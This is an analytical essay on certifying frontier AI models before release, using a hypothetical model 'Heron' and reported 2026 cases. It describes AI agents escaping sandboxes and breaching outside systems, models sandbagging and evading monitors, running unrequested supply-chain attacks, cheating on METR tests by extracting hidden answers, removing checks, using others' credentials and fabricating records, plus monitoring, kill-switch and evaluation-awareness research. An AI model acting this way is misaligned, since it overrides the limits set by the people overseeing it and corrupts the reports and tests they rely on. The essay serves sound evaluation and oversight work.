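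Developers usually assess a model's capabilities first and assess its safeguards only if it crosses a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. If Heron can't help with weapons even with every filter off, testing its weapons filters would waste experts' time. That time matters because, as the Forum notes, few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments of this kind.

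The shortcut also makes underestimating a model much riskier than overestimating it. If the stage 3 testers used clumsy prompts or poor tools and underestimated Heron, nobody would go on to test its weapons filters. An overestimate would only lead to some unnecessary tests. To justify skipping those tests, a result should therefore fall well below the threshold, and the certifier should record how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

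Conduct tests can cast doubt on the capability results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the tests and safeguards for a model it released in September 2026, states that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in evaluations, without detection. This happened in adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. If Heron did the same without prompting, the certifier would have to repeat stage 3.

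Security must sometimes be in place before stage 6. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment at its High level, and during development too at the higher Critical level. If Heron's hacking ability were Critical, the developer would have to protect Heron from theft during testing, and stage 6 would only confirm that the protection had worked.

### When tests reached real systems

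Several incidents in 2026 showed why the test environment must be secure before anyone tests a model's hacking skills. In July, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report in Thanh Niên based on AFP, adds that OpenAI agents accessed the Australian health statistics site and websites run by US federal agencies without authorisation.

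Anthropic said its Claude models also breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests and traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

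OpenAI changed its testing, first by restricting what models under test could reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a pause on research in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI then assessed each workload before letting it resume, and by November it was training frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of the new environment, so that staff can find weaknesses first.

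It also extended its automated monitoring to all evaluations of frontier models and all frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Staff should pause a run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to Help Net Security, monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, which may tempt a developer under pressure to monitor less.

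OpenAI tested the monitors by replaying the July incident. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. The September incident was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but by then the model had reached the internet.

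The third change was a faster way to stop a model. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the frontier research models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

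OpenAI reported these measures itself, so a certifier would want to see them work. For Heron, that means hiring people to attack the test environment before stage 3, and again when there is a more capable version, because that version may escape an environment that contained the earlier one.

Cutting off the internet also makes tests less realistic, so evaluators need convincing copies of outside services. UK AISI used this approach when it tested Astra on simulated open-source projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into the projects, but touched no real systems.

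### How GPT-6 Astra reached release

Astra's published record covers all eight stages in some form. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. The table shows what followed. It draws mainly on the system card, with details from Help Net Security and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

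| Stage | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for hacking | Strict monitoring of all Astra's tool use |
| 2. Environment | OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems after the July incident | A pause for work that did not meet the new rules |
| 3. Capability | OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold | Mandatory safeguards inside the company too |
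| 4. Safeguards | OpenAI and outsiders tried to get past Astra's refusals; the firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on tests of malicious instructions hidden in other content | Fixes and further testing |
| 5. Conduct | OpenAI, UK AISI and Apollo Research ran alignment tests | Monitoring of customers' tool use as well |
| 6. Security | OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened access | A condition of internal use |
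| 7. Release | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September | Defensive work only at first; more for trusted users later |
| 8. Monitoring | OpenAI monitored use and corrected its card; UK AISI published a study | Revised results and new cautions in the card |

Astra reached Critical, the highest capability level on OpenAI's scale, and still went on sale. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical result requires safeguards but does not prohibit release, so the decision depended on stages 4 to 6.

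The results on Astra's conduct were mixed. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A certifier would want to know how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour and how much from reasoning that was harder to monitor. OpenAI points out that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

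UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked it to. Constantin gives a figure of 6.3% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct because the tests differed, but a certifier would have to explain the discrepancy before signing.

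The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes sections on UK AISI's alignment and monitoring tests and on Apollo Research's alignment tests. UK AISI's study came out on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release. Outsiders contributed evidence, but OpenAI made every decision about the model, including how to weigh conflicting evidence.

In September, OpenAI also used conduct tests to decide against launching GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without permission. A developer can evidently cancel a release without a regulator. But chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as fairly routine because the model would not have been good for users, so the case does not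 show what a company would do with a dangerous model that its customers liked.

### One gate or several

A certification regime could have one gate, just before public release, or a series of gates that each allow wider use. OpenAI now describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances. The company also restricted internal use of Astra before making it broadly available to staff.

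Staged release can reveal problems that testers miss. Suppose Heron makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching one, whereas early users who give it 200,000 tasks would see about 20. The developer can then fix the problem before millions of people have access. OpenAI reports that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards it launched for customers.

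The early users bear the risk, however, and somebody has to check that each expansion meets its conditions. A single gate at launch is easier to police because the launch date is public, but it comes too late for a Critical model.

Several gates seem better than one for an interim certificate. The certifier can first approve release to a small group of users, then refuse to extend the certificate if the results are bad. This works only while the developer controls access, so the certifier would have to demand all the evidence before an open-weight release.

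### The safety case

The evidence from these gates has to go into one document, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a list of test scores, it explains why the evidence justifies release, so reviewers can challenge the reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

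A much-shortened safety case for Heron's hacking risk might look like this, with invented results:

- Claim: Heron, as the developer offers it through its own chat service, does not give attackers significant help in breaking into well-protected systems.
- Argument: Heron has dangerous hacking skills when its safeguards are off. The claim therefore holds only if the filters block harmful requests, staff catch attackers who keep trying, and nobody can steal the model and run it without filters.
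- Evidence: Outside testers spent 2,000 hours attacking the filters and found two methods that worked. The developer fixed both, and neither worked in a retest. Staff caught nine out of ten simulated attackers within a day. Security auditors found that 200 employees could copy the model.

The certifier should refuse to sign. The filters look fairly good, but the argument depends on all three conditions, and 200 possible thieves are too many to meet the third. The developer could cut that number to ten and try again. The retest is also weaker than it looks, because it covered only the two attacks the testers already knew about. A new search might find another.

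The Frontier Model Forum lists common errors for reviewers to look for, including selectively using favourable data and assuming that a lack of evidence of danger proves safety. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI guarded against the second error by adding a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what claims about a model's conduct might look like. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the firm will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These four claims support one another well. A model might behave well during a test because it recognises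 the test, so records of real use are a useful check, but they are reassuring only if monitors would have noticed an attempt.

OpenAI wants to use such documents well before the release decision. On 28 September 2026, in the week after its model reached the internet during training, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

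The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would review their training data, track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further training, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The article notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so a developer would need a further safety case before release.

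Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

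These rules would probably improve decisions, since a single worried manager could stop a run. But everyone with a veto would work for the developer. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. An outside certifier would benefit from the proposal even without a veto, because the developer would have to write down its reasoning and predictions before it knew how the training turned out. The certifier could later compare the predictions with the results.

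### What the certificate should state

If the certifier accepts the safety case, it has to tell customers on the certificate what the approval covers. An entry for Heron might read as follows.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Heron 1.0, with a digital fingerprint of the model file |
| Configuration | The developer's chat service, with its current filters, web search on and code execution off |
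| Scope | Hacking, weapons and conduct in office work; no finding on bias, privacy or accuracy |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model, and customers cannot retrain it |
| Conditions | Monitoring stays on, and staff review urgent alerts within 30 minutes |
| Evidence | Who ran each test, on what date and with what access |
| Expiry | Three months after signing |
| Changes that void it | Further training, weaker filters, new tools, wider access, or theft of the model |

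The digital fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Customers who use Heron through a website cannot check the fingerprint, because the file stays on the developer's servers. The certifier would need a contractual right to inspect those servers and confirm that customers are getting the version it approved.

Configuration matters because the same model can power very different products. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A certificate for Astra as a chatbot should not cover an agent that works all day with little supervision.

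New versions can also lose good qualities. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the two models, which it released in November, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anyone who assumed that earlier Astra results still applied would have missed both changes.

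If every small repair voided the certificate, developers would have a reason to delay repairs. The certifier could agree in advance on a short set of tests for minor changes, and the certificate would remain valid if the updated model passed them. Further training should require a fuller evaluation. OpenAI already publishes new results for some updates, as in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

A fixed expiry date covers changes outside the model, such as new attack methods. Three months is a matter of judgement, but a much longer period would be hard to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared only 75 days after Astra's.

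Certifiers and the developers who supply their data also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A certifier therefore needs a public register where it can correct, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and customers need to check the register before they rely on an old copy of a certificate. The contract should require the developer to report any change that might void the certificate. Until a regulator can demand that information, a developer that conceals a change risks only a contract dispute and the loss of its certificate.

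## What test results can and cannot prove

Much of the evidence behind a certificate comes from tests, and developers most like to report tests with no failures. Suppose testers ask Heron 300 times for help with an attack, and it refuses every time. That result is encouraging, but it proves less about Heron's safety than most customers would think.

### What 300 clean trials show

Let p be the probability that Heron fails in a single trial. Its chance of getting through one trial is then 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the certifier wants to know how high p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the certifier looks for the value of p at which

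(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on Heron's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Its true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a model that fails once in every 100 trials has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the test cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1% at 95% confidence. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that engineers have long used this approach to show that mechanical and electrical parts are reliable.

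A 1% failure rate over a million uses means 10,000 failures. The developer can probably accept that many rude replies, but 300 trials are far too few if the failure is useful advice on spreading a disease. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

Small test sets are also poor at confirming improvements. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of some harm, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and as evidence reports no failures on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to produce this result, so the test barely distinguishes them.

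The bound also assumes that the testers ran the test once. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, but a developer that repeats the whole test 20 times, with fresh prompts, has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run to show the certifier. The certificate should therefore be based on every run, including the failed ones.

The bound also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious formula that gives a bound of about 7% after 300 clean trials. The drawback is that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. A certifier should choose the formula before the test, for the same reason it should choose the threshold beforehand.

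### Related prompts, attackers and new kinds of failure

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, and test prompts are often similar to one another. Suppose Heron's 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways. If the wording doesn't affect Heron's behavior, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. A certifier should ask how many distinct requests a test contains, as well as how many prompts.

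The trials must also resemble real use, but attackers deliberately make real use differ from the trials. An ordinary user who gets a refusal usually gives up, while an attacker tries something different. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or publish the prompt that worked. A 1% failure rate in testing may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying for a few hours.

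Testers can respond by behaving like attackers, which Kaur shows can be far more informative than using a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a team of testers breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If that team attacks Heron and fails, the result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 example above. But a team that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models provides no information, because its chance of success doesn't depend on whether the model is safe.

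Certifiers also worry about failures that nobody has thought of, because developers can't fix a problem they don't know about. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much is still unknown. Suppose 1,000 realistic tasks reveal twelve kinds of failure in Heron, such as leaking a password, and five of those kinds occur only once. The chance that the next task reveals a new kind is then roughly 5 in 1,000.

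The usual margins of error for this estimate are valid only if testers decide in advance how many tasks to run. In practice, they look at the results and then decide whether to continue. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on how often new kinds of failure will occur. The bound remains valid however often testers check the results, so they can stop as soon as it falls below their chosen limit. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the bounds from the simpler methods tested. It holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as real tasks, or differ from it in a known way, and it doesn't measure how much damage the failures do.

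### Why failing to find a capability proves little

If testers can repeatedly get Heron to break into a well-protected practice network, they have shown that it has this ability. If they don't succeed, either Heron can't do it or they didn't find the way to make it do so. Running the same weak test another thousand times doesn't help determine which is true. Kaur shows formally that a clean result hardly changes the odds that a model could produce a harmful output under some other method.

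A negative result is therefore only as credible as the elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. They can give the model better tools, more attempts, more time, or extra training on similar tasks. Prompts matter too, and good ones don't necessarily transfer between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Questions that worked very well on one model could leave another close to guessing. Using the same set of questions for every model understated their ability to tell the transcripts apart by up to 0.08.

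A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, as Astra did in OpenAI's adversarial tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warned that a model could sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities, either by choice or because humans instructed it to. Doing badly might improve the model's chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

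For these reasons, a certifier should describe the tests rather than claim that Heron cannot break into the network. It could write that three specialists spent 200 hours trying to get Heron to break in, with named tools and 50 attempts per task, and that Heron never succeeded. A reader can then decide whether a serious attacker would try harder.

A search for failures can prove that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI "auditor agents" that use considerable computing power to look for misbehaviour and adapt their attempts as they go. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors were deliberately looking for misbehaviour, their success rate is a poor estimate of how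 often a normal customer would encounter it. To estimate that, a certifier needs a random sample of ordinary work.

### One model, three scores

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, and that decision can change the verdict. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 coding tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

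The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
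| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a standard required the whole confidence interval for a model's time horizon to be below 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by the first method and fail by the other two, even though the model and its answers were the same.

None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, although finding the hidden tests is itself a worrying skill. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

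METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. That judgement seems reasonable, but a certificate should make clear that OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and that the test METR had set out to run could not determine whether the model met the threshold.

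A standard could avoid some of this trouble by specifying in advance how to treat cheating and requiring results under the alternative treatments too. If all three treatments lead to the same verdict, the choice doesn't matter. If the verdicts differ, the certifier should withhold judgment until it has repaired the tasks and rerun them. Task instructions need the same care, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

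### Models that recognise a test

The tests so far rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current task is a test, undermines that assumption.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an early demonstration of training to reduce covert actions, such as lying, withholding information and secretly breaking rules, in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They trained the models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour, then tested them in 26 setups across more than 180 environments. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

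The thirtyfold improvement came from tests in which the models often speculated, in their written reasoning, that they were being tested. The training made them do so more explicitly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed those remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models' belief that they were in a test, so a certifier could not use the 0.4% as an estimate for ordinary use.

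Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 746 transcripts, and scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, each company's newest model scored highest in its family. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models were approaching American ones at this by June 2026. In November, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

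However, models do not always behave better when they recognize a test. On 3 November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They also did worse in the test cases than in the real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

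The researchers explain this by what the models took the test to be for. When the models correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. A certifier who assumed that tests always make a model look better than it is would have been wrong about all six models, though six is a small sample and the test cases were only approximately matched with real ones.

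The test was still useful, since OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. Such a test could support the claim that Heron 1.1 respects warnings more reliably than Heron 1.0, even if it could not support a particular failure rate for either.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a chance to cheat, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Such measurements are expensive, so peralice tested only the wording change that seemed most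 informative. If one sentence about testing changes the result that much, the certifier should not present either figure as the model's normal rate.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is easier than examining its internal activity, but it misses models that recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it had recognized the test, and the internal signal barely correlated with such signs in the responses.

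Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models can recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluators measured. A certificate should specify this too, because noticing a test, mentioning it and acting differently are separate, and only acting differently makes a result wrong.

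Realistic tests help, but realism is hard to maintain. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the responses of software tools. If the simulated responses are inconsistent, the new model may detect that it is being tested. Later models may also detect tests that earlier ones did not, so a certifier cannot simply reuse last year's tests.

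Records of real use are the best check on test results, but they arrive late, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. After a model built for long tasks caused incidents, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in real use. For Heron, the certifier could compare the results of its conduct tests with the developer's records of internal use before approving a wider release.

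Sometimes test results are too unreliable to support a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining would be harder for a certifier whose fee depends on issuing a certificate.

Awareness also makes very good results harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This leaves a developer with no result that would satisfy everyone, but as with Astra's fall in flags, the improvement is reassuring only if the chance of detection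 has stayed the same.

### How much risk remains after a pass

The chance that tests detect an unsafe system also determines how much a pass is worth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for certificates and 100 of them are unsafe. The tests catch 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones.

Of the 100 unsafe systems, 70 fail and 30 pass. Of the 900 safe systems, 90 fail and 810 pass. So 840 systems get certificates, of which 30 are unsafe. The chance that a certified system is unsafe is 30/840, or about 3.6%.

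This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The tests usefully reduced the risk from 10% to 3.6%. But a customer who took the certificate to mean "safe" would still be wrong about one certified system in 28. The next table varies only the catch rate.

| Unsafe systems caught | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is unsafe |
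|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 70 | 8.0% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

In the first row, the tests fail safe and unsafe systems equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a system is safe. Customers could not easily detect weak tests from the number of certificates. Between the 70% row and the 30% row, the risk that a certified system is unsafe more than doubles, but the number of certificates rises only from 840 to 880. If new models learned to recognise the tests, or developers could choose lenient auditors, certificates would become much weaker evidence of safety while looking much the same to customers.

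The starting risk matters just as much. If 30% of the applicants were unsafe instead of 10%, the original tests would leave a 12.5% chance that a certified system was unsafe. A certifier has less reason to expect a model to be safe when the model has abilities that no earlier model had, so the certifier might demand stronger tests.

Adding a second test may help a great deal or not at all. If it also catches 70% of unsafe systems and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, only 9 of the 30 remaining unsafe systems pass, along with 729 safe ones, and the risk that a passing system is unsafe drops to 1.2%. But if the 30 passed because they can recognise tests, including the second one, all 30 pass again. The second test still wrongly fails another 81 safe systems, so the risk rises slightly, to 4.0%. Before adding more tests of the same kind, a certifier should look for a source of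 evidence that fails for different reasons, such as monitoring of real use.

The example also shows why developers will dispute failures. Of the 160 systems that fail, 90 are safe, so a developer that says its failed system is safe will be right more often than not. A fair scheme needs a retest or an appeal, but letting developers retake the same test until they pass will lower the catch rate.

Nobody knows these percentages for frontier models, and safety isn't a simple yes or no. The catch rate is the easiest to investigate. Researchers already train "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden objective. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one with a built-in marker that labels each time the model recognizes a test. A certifier could mix such models with normal ones, hide which is which from its testers, and count how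 many they catch. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably overstate the real catch rate. But a certifier that has never tried this has little basis for claiming any catch rate.

### Is it too early for pass or fail?

Some experts think these problems rule out certificates for individual models, at least for now. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, results often come without a statement of uncertainty, and models change after the test. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and they want any standards body to acknowledge that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. The Center for Democracy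 and Technology also considers it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

A good deal of evidence supports this view, including METR's three scores. But certifying processes would still require a way to measure whether models are safe, because somebody would have to show that developers with approved processes release safer models. Management-system standards have the same problem. Monitoring can also miss unsafe behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test may be able to recognise a monitor.

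Imperfect tests can still support limited claims. Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Each finding would come with its assumptions and would lapse automatically if a key one stopped being true. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, where early drug approvals relied on small trials that had found no harm. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators continued to rely on trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make.

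Kaur applies this idea to eight sets of AI tests and finds current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on the harm. A certifier can give a pass or fail on whether a chatbot insults customers more than once in 100 conversations, because a test of reasonable size is enough to measure that rate, but it should not give one on whether a model will ever help someone start a pandemic.

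Critics of graded claims can fairly object that customers will ignore the grades, because a sales page will say "certified" and few buyers will read the assumptions. This objection is hard to answer without some control over how developers advertise their certificates. A weaker objection is that the developer must still either release the model or hold it back, however subtle the evidence is. The developer can also release the model to a few people before releasing it to everyone.

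A certifier can use the 3/n bound to set the size of each step. After 300 clean trials, Heron's certifier might allow 1,000 supervised uses. If the failure rate is really 1%, about ten of those uses will fail, with staff on hand to deal with them. If 3,000 supervised uses then pass without a failure, the bound falls to 0.1% and the certifier can allow more. The certifier should adjust the bound for failures that supervisors miss. If they notice only half of all failures, the bound is 0.2%. The early users should also include some who do demanding or unusual work, because otherwise the clean record will provide little evidence about such work later.

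A certifier can learn from early failures if people can notice and repair them. But when a single failure could kill thousands, the certifier has to rely on other evidence, such as a wide gap between the model's abilities and those an attacker would need, or several safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If that evidence is weak, the certifier can still certify the model for ordinary risks, but the certificate should state that the certifier has made no finding on the catastrophic risk.

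## How much evaluators can see, and how much assurance that allows

An evaluator who suspects that Heron deliberately underperformed on a hacking test can learn little by chatting with it. Reading its reasoning gives the evaluator a better chance of finding out, and studying its training gives a better chance still. Without a regulator, the developer decides how much each evaluator sees.

### Seven forms of access

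The table lists the main forms of access, from shallowest to deepest. An evaluator could not check the claim in any row with only the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A claim this makes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Heron as any customer gets it | Heron refuses these 300 harmful requests |
| Model without safeguards | Heron with refusals and filters off | Heron cannot carry out this attack, even when it tries to help |
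| Visible reasoning | The full text Heron writes while it works towards an answer | Heron did not write out a plan to fail the test |
| Model internals | Heron's parameters and the activity inside it | Heron did not silently recognise the test |
| Training records | Data, logs, rewards and intermediate versions | The developer did not reward Heron for hiding mistakes |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with employees | Managers followed the release policy when the safety team objected |
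| Continuous presence | Desks, company laptops and internal systems for months | The developer keeps to its rules between audits |

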